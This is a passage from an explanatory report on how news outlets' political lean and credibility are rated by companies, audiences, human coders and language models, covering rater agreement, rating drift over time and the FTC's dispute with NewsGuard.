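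GPT-4 was also much better at telling left from right than at judging how far left an outlet was. Among the 556 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check puts on the left or far left, the correlation fell to 0.12. A narrow range of ratings lowers any correlation, but the correlation for sites on the right was 0.43.

Models differ a great deal in how accurately they classify news outlets. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked five older models to sort outlets into left, centre and right by name alone, and checked the answers against Media Bias/Fact Check.

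| Model | All outlets correct | Left correct | Centre correct | Right correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 87.4% | 73.8% | 93.4% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.9% | 75.0% | 94.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 75.0% | 94.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6% | 53.7% | 69.9% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.2% | 76.2% | 19.2% | 81.9% |

A model that always answered "centre" would have been right for 42.7% of the outlets. Llama 3 8B did only a little better, and far worse than the older Llama 2 model of about the same size. Llama 3 8B recognised most of the outlets on the left, but only 32% of those it labelled left belonged there. A developer who used its labels would have given many of the places meant for left-wing outlets to centrist ones. Developers have to test the particular model they use, because a good result for one model is little evidence that another will do well.

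Most models have trouble rating obscure outlets. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of 7,523 sites. The larger models in each family more often responded that they lacked information about a site, while the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar web address. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, similarly found that larger models often refused to rate Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets and that smaller ones were more likely to make things up.

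The wording of the question seems to matter less than the choice of model, if the wording is neutral. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, tested three open-weight models on 27 American and 20 German outlets. They wrote each prompt in English and German, asked the model either to "rate" the outlet or to give its "opinion", and repeated every prompt ten times.

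The models' ratings of lean correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.83 to 0.85 for the American outlets and 0.93 to 0.97 for the German ones. Neither the language nor the wording had much effect on accuracy. The models differed in consistency. Even on the setting that should give the least random answers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B gave its most common answer only 87% of the time, compared with 98% for Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-OSS also produced a usable answer less often in German (89.0%) than in English (93.6%).

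Telling a model to take a side has a much larger effect. When Yang and Menczer told their nine models to identify as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites in their credibility ratings. When told to identify as a Democrat, eight favoured left-leaning sites. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore rate the same newspaper differently for two people.

A model that agrees closely with Media Bias/Fact Check may be repeating the company's ratings rather than making its own judgement, since the ratings are on the open web and may be in the training data. In the study by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations mentioned AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check by name. The model may have relied on them more often, since it could repeat a rating without naming its source. A current chatbot with web search can look the rating up. In either case, the developer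 gets a copy of a panel's rating, including any mistakes, and the agreement is no evidence that the panel was right.

Models have done much worse when judging articles by their text. *Left, Right, or Center?* tested whether nine models could match AllSides' label for an article, given its headline and body. AllSides labels individual articles as well as outlets, after several rounds of staff review, according to *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026). Random guessing would have been right a third of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the label 48% of the time, GPT-5 47.5% and the weakest, Ministral 3, 33.5%. All the commercial models labelled too many articles as centre.

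These results are hard to compare directly with the tests that used outlets' names, because those tests used different models and labels. But the gap is what one would expect if models rely mostly on an outlet's reputation and are much worse at detecting its politics from an ordinary news report.

Language models gave better results for television. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4o score a sample of segments from 0 for strongly liberal to 100 for strongly conservative, then used those scores to train a smaller model that could process all 3.5 million segments. The smaller model's scores correlated at 0.92 with those of human coders. Cable news is often openly partisan, which makes the task easier. The coders also judged the same segments as the model, whereas *Left, Right, or Center?* used a prompt that could not be checked against the instructions AllSides gives its staff.

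### When the rater has a lean of its own

One reason to balance an AI system's sources is the worry that the model will otherwise favour one side. If a language model also rates the sources, its ratings can have the same political lean they are supposed to correct.

A model that scores mildly left-wing reporting as neutral might place every outlet one point too far to the right on a scale from −3 to +3. It would then rate outlets at −2, −1 and 0 as −1, 0 and +1. A developer who took an equal share from each would think the sources averaged 0, when their true average was −1. If the developer then audited the system with the same model, the audit would have the same error and show a perfect balance.

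The error in a real model may be smaller and may not be in the expected direction. Hernandes and Corsi found that GPT-4 placed outlets an average of 0.08 points further left than Media Bias/Fact Check did, on a scale of the same length. If Media Bias/Fact Check was right, a developer who used GPT-4's ratings would choose sources very slightly too far to the right. We can't tell from the comparison which of the two was wrong.

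The evidence of a political lean is stronger in models' judgements of credibility. When Yang and Menczer assigned no role to the nine models they tested, seven rated left-leaning sites more favourably, relative to human experts' ratings, than right-leaning ones. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, found a similar pattern when they showed three models the homepages of 2,302 outlets. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models rated right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than left-leaning or centrist ones.

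The same three models largely agreed with NewsGuard about which outlets lean left and which lean right. A model can therefore identify an outlet's lean correctly and still remove too many outlets from one side when it screens for reliability. But both studies treat the human ratings as correct, and conservative critics of NewsGuard would say that the models and the humans share a bias.

Averaging the answers of several models is unlikely to solve the problem, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In Yang and Menczer's study, the models' credibility ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models learned from much of the same text. They also averaged the ratings that each model gave as a Democrat and as a Republican. The average was usually closer to the experts' ratings than either role's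 ratings were, but telling the model to be an Independent worked about as well.

Dutta and colleagues repeated their analysis with four other models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which has a more conservative reputation than OpenAI's models. The five models differed in where they placed programmes and how widely they spread the scores, but all put Fox News further from neutral than MSNBC. A model's own lean may therefore matter little when a researcher only wants to know which of two outlets is more partisan. Source balancing also requires deciding where the left ends and the centre begins, and the models disagreed about that. To set that boundary, a developer needs a reference other than a model, such as a sample of articles that people from both parties have rated.

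## Whether the ratings agree and what they measure

A developer can use article ratings from people in both parties as a reference only if the raters give similar answers. Statisticians call this consistency reliability, but "rater agreement" is the safer term here because an outlet's reliability rating refers to its accuracy. Raters who agree can still all be wrong, so it also matters whether very different methods, such as panels and audience scores, put outlets in the same order. Researchers call this convergent validity. Even if every method agrees, the ratings may measure something that is only correlated with political lean, such as an outlet's reputation or who reads it.

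### How much raters agree

The rating companies' own figures are little help in judging whether raters agree, because Ad Fontes Media's analysts may revise their scores after talking to each other and AllSides' reviewers discuss an outlet before they score it. Academic studies in which people rated articles independently are more informative.

Spinde, Kreuter and colleagues (2021), in *Do You Think It's Biased?*, tested how much people's judgments of bias depend on the question they are asked. They collected 824 questions from earlier research on how people perceive news and condensed them to 48. Each of 663 Americans then read one of 190 articles as plain text and answered all 48 questions on a scale from −10 to +10. For each question, the team calculated how much of the variation in answers came from differences between articles rather than between readers of the same article.

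| What readers had to judge | Variation that comes from the article |
|---|---|
| Whether the author opposes or supports the article's subject | 48.4% |
| Whether the article is biased against or towards its subject | 32.6% |
| "This article is biased" | 21.5% |
| "How biased is the article?" | 19.9% |
| Where the article falls between "biased" and "unbiased" | 11.4% |
| Whether the article will affect another person's attitude | 0.0% |

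Readers agreed fairly well about which side an author was on and much less about how biased the article was. Small changes in a question's wording also affected agreement. Readers agreed almost twice as well when responding to "This article is biased" as when choosing between "biased" and "unbiased", although the two questions are practically the same.

Averaging several readers improves matters. If a fraction ρ of the variation comes from the article, the average of k readers has a reliability of

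kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where 1 would mean that a new group of readers always gave the same result. For "How biased is the article?", three readers reach only 0.43 and twenty reach 0.83. For the question about the author's support, three readers reach 0.74. Ad Fontes also uses three people per article. That would be too few if they were ordinary readers answering a general question about bias, but the company trains its analysts and gives them reference points, which should help.

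Detailed instructions can produce good agreement between two people. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (Arnold and Küpfer, 2024) used a measure of political lean to test a method for analysing news photographs. Two research assistants scored 120 articles about climate change from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right) without seeing which outlet had published them. Their scores correlated at 0.81. The assistants gave 54.2% of the articles the same score and differed by at most one point on 86.7%.

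Some of that agreement comes from the instructions, which defined in advance what counts as left and right. They told coders to rate an article strongly left-wing if it called climate change an urgent crisis and demanded binding emissions targets, and strongly right-wing if it called climate change a hoax. Someone who thinks the science shows an urgent crisis might object to this rule, but a coder who followed it would still give the same score as everyone else.

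### The hostile media effect

Readers disagree about bias partly because of their own politics. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed Stanford students the same American television reports about the 1982 massacre in two refugee camps in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. The two groups also remembered different proportions of favourable and unfavourable references to Israel. Researchers use the term "hostile media effect" for this tendency to see coverage as biased against one's own side.

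In a bias rating, the effect would lead conservatives to place an outlet too far left and liberals to place it too far right. Giving each group equal weight, as AllSides does, cancels these errors only if they are the same size. Suppose an outlet's true position is 0 and the centre group rates it correctly, but liberals rate it +1 and conservatives −4. The average of the three groups is −1, which AllSides would label Lean Left.

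AllSides' blind surveys remove the outlet's name, so people can't rate it on reputation alone. But the hostile media effect can also arise from the content. The students in 1985 had just watched the reports they were judging, and they could have seen bias in what the reporters said even with the network's logo hidden.

Spinde and colleagues' readers, who leaned liberal on average, also saw articles without branding. Articles that seemed more conservative to them also seemed slightly more biased (a correlation of 0.19) and less factual (−0.27). When the team used AllSides' ratings instead of the readers' own impressions, the correlations shrank to 0.07 and −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Readers may have trusted an article less once they decided it was conservative. But AllSides mostly rated the outlet rather than the particular article, which would weaken any correlation.

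### Whether different methods agree

The broadest comparison uses the DomainDemo dataset, which scores websites by the politics of the American voters who share them. Yang and colleagues compared these scores with seven other sets of ratings. They used Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two lists rank the same outlets. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relationship.

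| Compared with | How it was made | Outlets in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues | Facebook audiences | 398 | 0.940 |
| Eady and colleagues | Sharing by Twitter users and politicians | 179 | 0.929 |
| Buntain and colleagues | Facebook audiences | 2,480 | 0.916 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Panel rating | 2,986 | 0.765 |
| AllSides | Panel rating | 189 | 0.736 |
| AllSides community | Votes by readers | 189 | 0.613 |
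| Robertson and colleagues | Paid online raters | 358 | 0.486 |

The scores based on sharing come from two social networks but agree almost perfectly. The panel ratings agree with them less closely, though still clearly. Coarse labels explain little of this drop, because dividing a perfectly ordered list into five equal groups would still leave a correlation of 0.98. Yang and colleagues conclude that panels and audiences pick up different signals.

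Ratings by ordinary people agree least with the audience scores. The two AllSides rows are the fairest comparison, because they cover the same number of outlets from the same company's list. There, the readers' votes agree less with the audience scores than the company's official ratings do. This doesn't prove that the votes are less accurate, since the audience scores and official ratings could agree because both partly reflect an outlet's reputation.

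### Agreement on sides, disagreement on the centre

Arnold and Küpfer checked their assistants' scores against two companies' published ratings as of July 2026. The averages for each outlet correlated at 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.95 with Ad Fontes. These correlations are high, but they come from only seven and eight outlets respectively, with 15 articles from each.

| Outlet | Blind coders (−5 to +5) | Media Bias/Fact Check (−10 to +10) | Ad Fontes (−42 to +42) |
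|---|---|---|---|
| Wonkette | −2.70 | −8.0 | −25.02 |
| Advocate | −1.80 | −6.4 | −12.43 |
| Esquire | −1.13 | Left (no score) | −18.65 |
| CNN | −0.67 | −3.6 | −6.27 |
| Newsmax | +0.13 | +7.8 | +13.32 |
| Breitbart | +0.60 | +8.1 | +13.57 |
| Fox News | +0.63 | +8.0 | +11.24 |
| RedState | +1.87 | +8.5 | +21.33 |

The sample also makes a high correlation easy to get, because it contains four outlets from the left, four from the right and none that the researchers chose as centrist. If a rater knew only which side each outlet was on and scored every left-wing outlet −1 and every right-wing one +1, those scores would correlate at 0.94 with Ad Fontes and 0.99 with Media Bias/Fact Check. The blind coders did about as well on one comparison and worse on the other. The check therefore confirms that the coders could tell left from right, but it gives very little evidence about whether they could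 tell how far left or right an outlet was.

The two companies' scores correlate at 0.97 across the seven outlets both have scored. Yet Media Bias/Fact Check puts Fox News 80% of the way to the right-hand end of its scale, and Ad Fontes puts it 27% of the way. By the cut-offs in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026), Media Bias/Fact Check's score of 8.0 for Fox is just enough for "Extreme Right Bias", while its 7.8 for Newsmax falls in the milder "Right Bias" category. Ad Fontes rates Newsmax further right than Fox.

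The blind coders placed Newsmax almost exactly in the middle. The material must explain some of this, since a climate article can be a plain news report and the collection included film listings. But a correlation of 0.92 still allowed one rater to call an outlet neutral and another to place it near the far right.

This can happen because a correlation doesn't depend on where each rater puts the middle. Suppose one rater scores nine outlets from −4 to +4, and another scores each outlet two points further left, from −6 to +2. The correlation is 1. But if both raters define the centre as −1 to +1, each rates three outlets as centre, and only one outlet is on both lists.

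The same problem occurs with real ratings of CNN. Media Bias/Fact Check places it in Left-Center, well outside its middle category. Ad Fontes has it 0.27 points outside a middle band that is 12 points wide, so a few new articles could move it in. Yang's audit of AI citations counts it as centrist. All three place CNN to the left of zero, so a researcher may get a similar answer from any of them about whether AI systems cite more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets. But a developer who wants to fill a third of the places with centre outlets has to decide whether CNN qualifies, and can't do that from a correlation coefficient.

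Researchers can avoid the problem by using only outlets on which the companies agree. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, chose outlets that AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check all put in the same category. This makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out disputed outlets, many of which probably lie near the boundaries of the centre. Only two of the 35 outlets in their final comparison were in the centre, perhaps partly because the team also wanted outlets with distinct political biases.

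### One question, three sets of ratings

The choice of rater can change how strong a finding looks. Kim and Kim (2021), in *The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Provaccine Views*, studied 2,328 Facebook groups and pages that discussed vaccines between 2012 and 2020. They gave each source that the groups linked to an anti-vaccine affinity score:

(a − p) / (a + p)

where a is the share of anti-vaccine groups' posts that used the source and p is the share of pro-vaccine groups' posts that did. A source that only anti-vaccine groups used scores +1. Kim and Kim then tested whether sources further to the right had higher scores, using three different measures of lean.

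| Measure of lean | Sources | Correlation with anti-vaccine affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues' audience scores | 329 | 0.42 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 961 | 0.14 |
| AllSides | 191 | 0.47 |

All three correlations point in the same direction, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. But lean accounts for about 22% of the variation in the ranking of sources by anti-vaccine affinity with AllSides' ratings, and only 2% with Media Bias/Fact Check's. A paper that used only one company's ratings could have reported either a substantial political divide or a barely noticeable one, depending on the company.

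Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap. If the sources were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.35 to 0.57 for AllSides and 0.08 to 0.20 for Media Bias/Fact Check, which do not overlap.

However, the different samples could explain all of it. AllSides had rated 296 outlets at the time, and Bakshy and colleagues' list covered the 500 sites people shared most on Facebook. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 1,920 sources, so its sample must include many smaller ones. If the larger sample includes all 191 AllSides outlets, and the correlation among them is 0.47 with either company's ratings, the remaining 770 sources would need a correlation of only about 0.06 to bring the total down to 0.14. Small sources could easily correlate that weakly, because Kim and Kim included any source that at least five groups had used, and a handful of posts can push a rarely used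 source's affinity score to +1 or −1.

Two other results suggest that the sample of outlets affects the correlation more than the choice of rater does. The audience scores, which share no method with AllSides, gave nearly the same correlation on a similar kind of list. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check matched the DomainDemo audience scores about equally well. Running all three measures on the outlets they have in common would settle the question, but Kim and Kim did not report doing this.

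### What the number measures

AllSides and Ad Fontes Media aim to measure different things. AllSides aims to capture the average American's judgement. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which used AllSides ratings to study what the platform promoted, describes them as showing how people in the United States perceive an outlet's bias. Ad Fontes rates what an outlet publishes, and its *Content Analysis Methodology Paper 1* (2024) rejects polling as a method. If the public is wrong about an outlet's bias, the two companies' ratings of it should differ even if both are accurate.

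An outlet's reputation can also affect its rating directly. According to Spinde and colleagues' account of AllSides' methods in 2021, an editor doing an independent review also looked at what other media had reported about the outlet's politics. An outlet known as left-wing could therefore be rated left-wing partly because of that reputation. This matters most for small outlets, which may never get a blind survey to check the rating.

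Most readers also take "biased" to mean something other than "left" or "right". In Spinde and colleagues' data, how biased an article seemed had a correlation of −0.72 with how factual it seemed, but only 0.19 with its perceived left-right position. When people say that an article is biased, they often seem to mean that they don't believe it. A survey that asks "How biased is this outlet?" may therefore measure perceived reliability more than political lean. AllSides avoids this by asking people to place content on a left-right scale.

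A strong lean also doesn't necessarily mean that an outlet omits more facts. Jaradat and colleagues trained a language model to identify important statements about an event, then counted how many each outlet omitted. Across 2,453 events, the average score was 15.1 for outlets on the left, 10.3 for the centre-left, 8.4 for the centre, 8.3 for the centre-right and 8.9 for the right. Right-wing outlets therefore omitted only slightly more than centrist ones.

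The omission scores correlated at 0.32 with AllSides' bias ratings and at 0.28 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, and neither correlation was statistically significant. There were six outlets on the left and two in the centre, so one unusual outlet could change the averages considerably. The test may also favour the centre, because the people who labelled the training data first read an article from Reuters, which the raters consider least biased. Reuters' choice of what to report probably influenced what the labellers considered important.

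Ratings predict some things about readers. *Exploring partisans' biased and unreliable media consumption and their misinformed health-related beliefs* combined Ad Fontes' ratings of 129 sources with a survey of 3,276 American adults. The average bias and reliability ratings of the outlets people used helped predict whether they held inaccurate beliefs about COVID-19 and vaccination. This is evidence that the ratings are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they measure content, because a score based only on who reads each outlet might predict readers' beliefs just as well.

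### Whether the agreement is independent

Agreement between raters is much stronger evidence if they worked independently. AllSides' *Fact Check Bias Chart* lists third-party research among the company's methods, alongside its surveys and reviews. The companies also judge one another. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Ad Fontes Media* rates its competitor "Least Biased", with a score of −1.0, and praises its methodology. The raters therefore know one another's work, though this doesn't show that they copy one another's scores. All three also place outlets on a scale built around American politics.

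Shared errors also limit what a developer gains by averaging ratings, as Ground News does. If three raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.58 points. If the errors correlate at 0.8, perhaps because the outlets' reputations influenced all three raters, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to 0.93 points.

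Researchers can make the agreement look stronger than it is by testing new measures against the same few lists. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) took the lean of 951 British and American outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check and used GPT-4o to label 307 more. It justified this by citing earlier research in which a GPT-4 model's ratings correlated highly with Media Bias/Fact Check's. The author then checked a random tenth of the new labels, about 30 outlets. They matched AllSides or Ad Fontes, except for sports sites that the model had labelled as having no political bias. Here too, the model may have been reproducing the companies' ratings from its training data.

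*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) similarly found that ChatGPT's scores for news coverage lined up with AllSides' ratings of the outlets, and called the two "independent measures". The coverage came from nearly 10,000 of AllSides' own news round-ups, which place stories from the left, centre and right side by side. Some of those pages, including their labels, could have been in ChatGPT's training data, though it may still have judged each text on its merits.

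Two ratings can agree because one is partly calculated from the other. Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility rating includes its bias rating, so if a researcher uses both and finds that politically extreme outlets are less credible, part of that result comes from how the credibility rating is calculated.

The best evidence comes from comparing methods that use different data. The correlations of 0.74 and 0.77 between panel ratings and DomainDemo's audience scores are lower than many others in this literature, but they are more convincing because the panels read articles, while DomainDemo uses voter records and shared links. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) similarly compares a score based on the wording of articles with a measure of audience partisanship. Even these methods are not fully independent, since people may share an outlet's articles because they have heard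 that it is on their side.

Even a fairly independent check can be hard to interpret, as an example from Iceland shows. For *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts flagged poor sources among those an AI system had cited, and the researchers then looked up the same news outlets in a 2024 public survey. The outlets with the most flags had right-leaning, nationalist audiences, and few respondents considered them independent of political interests. The researchers treat this as independent support for the experts' judgement, but they call the survey measures exploratory because these describe an outlet's audience, not the cited articles, and cover only the citations to Icelandic news. The survey confirms that the flagged outlets share some traits, but experts who simply disliked nationalist politics would have produced the same pattern.

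## How an outlet's lean varies over time and between articles

An outlet's lean can change over the years, and the same newspaper may publish a plain news report and a fierce column on the same day. Comparisons between raters usually ignore this variation and treat an outlet's lean as one fixed number. A system that retrieves articles needs a rating that is current and fits the article it fetched.

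### Dated changes in ratings

In early 2025, AllSides announced that it had changed the Washington Post's rating from −2.20 to −1.63, which is still Lean Left, and WIRED's from Center to Left. It kept the same ratings for the Associated Press and the Washington Times.

The Post's score moved 0.57 points towards the centre, but the newspaper itself may not have changed. The gap between AP's two blind surveys in late 2024 was about three times as large. A presidential election took place between those surveys, but AP's coverage is unlikely to have changed by most of a rating category in two months. AP is only one case, and the announcement gives no margin of error for any score. Without one, a developer shouldn't treat a half-point change as a shift in an outlet's politics.

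WIRED's rating moved by at least three points, which is probably too much to be chance, but the magazine may not have moved that far. The new rating follows AllSides' panels, which concentrated on political coverage, rather than the public survey, which still put WIRED in the centre. A new administration also took office between the survey and the last review, so WIRED's coverage may have changed too. Either way, a developer who copied AllSides' list in 2024 would count a WIRED article as centre, and one who copied it in spring 2025 would count the same article as left.

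It can be equally hard to tell why a rating has stayed the same. The latest survey and panel review of the Washington Times average about +1.3, but AllSides kept the old score of +2.00 after also considering a survey and a review from 2022. Using older evidence stops one odd survey from changing a rating, but it also delays the response to a real change. Under AllSides' weights, a 15-month-old review counts for 55% as much as a new one. If an outlet scored −1.5 in the old review and −3.5 in the new one, the weighted average is

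(0.55 × (−1.5) + 1 × (−3.5)) / 1.55 = −2.79

The outlet would keep its Lean Left rating, even though the newer review put it in Left.

### Content, method and reference point

An outlet's rating can change because the outlet publishes different material, because the rating company changes its method, or because the politics the company measures the outlet against have shifted.

The best evidence of changes in content comes from cable television. Dutta and colleagues' study of programmes' language and the earlier study of guests' donations differ on which way CNN and MSNBC moved after the 2016 election, but by either measure a 2015 rating would have been out of date a few years later.

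Changes in method are easier to spot, at least when a company announces them. Media Bias/Fact Check has adopted a four-part formula, so an outlet it last reviewed before then may get a different score next time even if its content hasn't changed. AllSides moved The Bulwark from Lean Right to Left when it reviewed the outlet under its newer format. The move may also reflect a change in American politics, because conservatives who oppose Donald Trump now have less in common with the rest of the right.

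A moving reference point can change the score of an article that nobody has edited. Ad Fontes Media is the clearest case, because it uses the positions of each party's median leaders to define the line between "Strong" and "Hyper-Partisan". If, for example, that line is 24 points from the middle, an article that takes the same position as the median Republican leader scores +24. If Republican leaders later move 50% farther from the middle, the line stays at 24 but marks a more conservative position. The article is now only two-thirds of the way to the line, so it scores +16. That eight-point drop is about equal to the distance between The New York Times and the middle of Ad Fontes' scale.

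Parties also change sides on particular issues. An article in favour of free trade would have been close to the views of most Republican leaders in 2012 but far from Trump's in 2025. Analysts who compared it with the views of current officials would have good reason to rate it as less right-wing in 2025 than in 2012.

Audience scores can drift in a similar way. If a tabloid's readers switch from the Democrats to the Republicans, its score moves to the right even if the paper doesn't change.

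None of this is necessarily a mistake. Someone asking where an article stands in today's politics needs today's reference point. A researcher asking whether AI systems cite more left-leaning sources than they did five years ago needs a fixed one, because otherwise the answer could change even if the systems' citations hadn't.

A rating company could separate changes in an outlet from changes in measurement by keeping a set of old articles and asking its current analysts to score them again without seeing the dates. The change in the outlet's rating then has two parts:

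(new articles now − old articles now) + (old articles now − old articles then)

An outlet's rating can change because the outlet changed or because the rating company measures it differently. Having today's analysts re-rate old articles helps separate the two. Suppose an outlet's 2022 articles averaged −1.5 at the time, while today's analysts give the same articles −2.1 and the outlet's new articles −2.4. The rating has moved by −0.9, but only −0.3 of that comes from the outlet. This test is imperfect because analysts know how the events in an old article turned out and may judge it differently. AllSides' announcement doesn't include such a test, so the causes of its rating changes are still partly guesswork.

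### Government pressure on the use of ratings

Ratings are also the subject of a legal dispute in the United States. The dispute centres on NewsGuard, which rates outlets' reliability rather than their political lean, but the resulting restrictions are broad enough to affect bias ratings too.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, believes that advertising agencies worked together to keep money away from publishers with disfavoured political views. In September 2025 it settled its objections to the agency Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of a rival, Interpublic. Under the settlement, Omnicom can no longer deny advertising to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly asks it to (FTC, 2025).

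WPP, Publicis and Dentsu accepted similar terms in April 2026, in a case brought by the FTC and eight states. Havas, the last of the six big agencies, followed in June, and the FTC has since reported that a federal court approved that order too. The government alleges, in the Nebraska Attorney General's Office's *Nebraska Joins FTC and Coalition of States in Promoting Competition* (2026), that the agencies agreed on a common "Brand Safety Floor" through their trade associations instead of competing to offer advertisers the best safety tools. It also alleges that firms such as NewsGuard used the label "misinformation" to cut off advertising to certain political views.

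The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP for ten years from directing advertising in the United States with lists or ratings based on political viewpoint, which the order defines to include labels such as "misinformation" and "bias". WPP also may not use ratings based on journalistic standards set by a third party. The first rule seems to cover the bias ratings of AllSides and Ad Fontes, and the second covers NewsGuard's scores. Advertisers can still tell WPP to use such a list, but WPP can't offer one client's list to another. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

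NewsGuard sees the orders as part of a campaign against it. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of its ratings, methods and customers going back to 2018. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the company handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued the agency in February 2026, alleging violations of its First and Fourth Amendment rights. NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for its journalism and that the Omnicom settlement effectively bars a large agency from buying its ratings. It says its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about their scores. FIRE (2026), the free-speech group that filed the suit, calls the ratings "quintessential journalistic activity".

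NewsGuard also points to statements by Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, who wrote in November 2024 that it had helped lead "collusive ad-boycotts". In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson replied that he was only describing possible violations of competition law. He noted that the demand to NewsGuard was one of seventeen still outstanding in the investigation, and that other recipients had not published the same kind of material. He also argued that NewsGuard didn't claim to have changed its behaviour. NewsGuard had said its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation, but Ferguson considered such costs a normal part of any inquiry.

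In April 2026 the FTC dropped its demand for records, saying its settlements with the agencies had made them unnecessary. A judge then refused a preliminary injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) quotes NewsGuard's lawyer as arguing at a hearing on 6 October that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones". Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked him what harm the FTC's actions had caused. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December, and the orders against the agencies remain in force.

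These orders concern the buying of advertising, so AI developers can still choose sources by rating. The risk to developers is indirect. A rating company that loses customers can afford fewer reviews, and one that fears an investigation has a reason to avoid scores that might anger the government. Neither side claims that NewsGuard has changed a score under pressure. If a rating company did, a developer who looked only at the published score couldn't tell whether the outlet itself had changed.

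### When variety looks like moderation

Even an up-to-date rating can be wrong about a particular article. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) scored individual news stories, as well as whole outlets, by the politics of the people who shared them. Its Twitter data came from a panel of 1.6 million accounts matched to American voters, and covered 369,675 political stories from 718 sites in 2017 and 2018. Its Facebook data covered 214,995 political stories from 780 sites and ran until February 2021.

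For each Twitter user, the team had an estimate from 0 to 100 of how likely that person was to be a Democrat. They converted it to a scale from −1 to +1:

(50 − p) / 50

where p is the estimate. Someone who is 80% likely to be a Democrat scores −0.6. A story's score is the average for all its shares, and an outlet's score is the average for all the shares of its stories.

An outlet can get an extreme score only if nearly all its stories appeal to the same side. Because no story can score below −1, an outlet whose stories average −0.9 can have at most 10% of them score zero or higher. If the average is −0.34, the limit is 66%. A moderate score can therefore come from stories that people in both parties share, or from a mixture of stories that each appeal to one party. Green and colleagues found that such mixtures are common. On both platforms, the closer an outlet's score was to zero, the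 more often its stories had audiences clearly different from its overall audience.

To decide what counted as clearly different, the team worked out how far a story's score might vary by chance. The New York Times had a score of −0.59, and the standard deviation among its shares was also 0.59. For a Times story with n shares, the 99% interval is

−0.59 ± 2.57 × 0.59 / √n

An editorial criticising a court decision on voter registration had 75 shares and scored −0.72, inside its interval of −0.76 to −0.41. Another editorial, condemning the shooting of the Republican congressman Steve Scalise, had 175 shares and scored +0.25, far outside its interval of −0.70 to −0.47. The team widened every interval by 0.1 on each side to exclude trivial differences.

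By this test, only 5% of the Times's stories differed from the newspaper's average. One label therefore seems to describe the Times's audience fairly well, but the test can miss large differences when a story has few shares. A Times story with ten shares, the study's minimum, would count as different only if its score reached about zero.

The Wall Street Journal is harder to sum up in one number. Its score of −0.34 was close to the Twitter average for political links, −0.39. Among the Journal's stories with at least 250 shares, the ten with the most Republican audiences were mostly conservative opinion pieces, while the ten with the most Democratic audiences were all news reports whose content was good for Democrats and bad for Republicans.

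Those twenty stories are extreme cases, but they help explain why other methods disagree about the Journal. Ad Fontes puts the Journal on the right, with a score that depends heavily on its opinion pages, while Groseclose and Milyo placed its news pages furthest left on their list. Both results could reasonably describe different parts of the newspaper.

Other outlets score near zero for different reasons. Mediaite mainly posts clips of politicians and pundits from across the spectrum, so people in each party find something they want to share. The Russian state broadcaster RT also scores near zero, but its audience varies less from story to story, because its politics don't align neatly with either American party. A developer who chose centre outlets by audience score alone could pick either one.

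To check whether the audience scores reflected what the stories said, the team had graduate students and postdoctoral researchers read 1,000 stories and judge whether each would appeal more to Democrats, more to Republicans or equally to both. Their judgements correlated at 0.75 with the stories' own scores and at 0.55 with the outlets' scores. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary stories, because the team oversampled stories whose scores were far from their outlets' averages.

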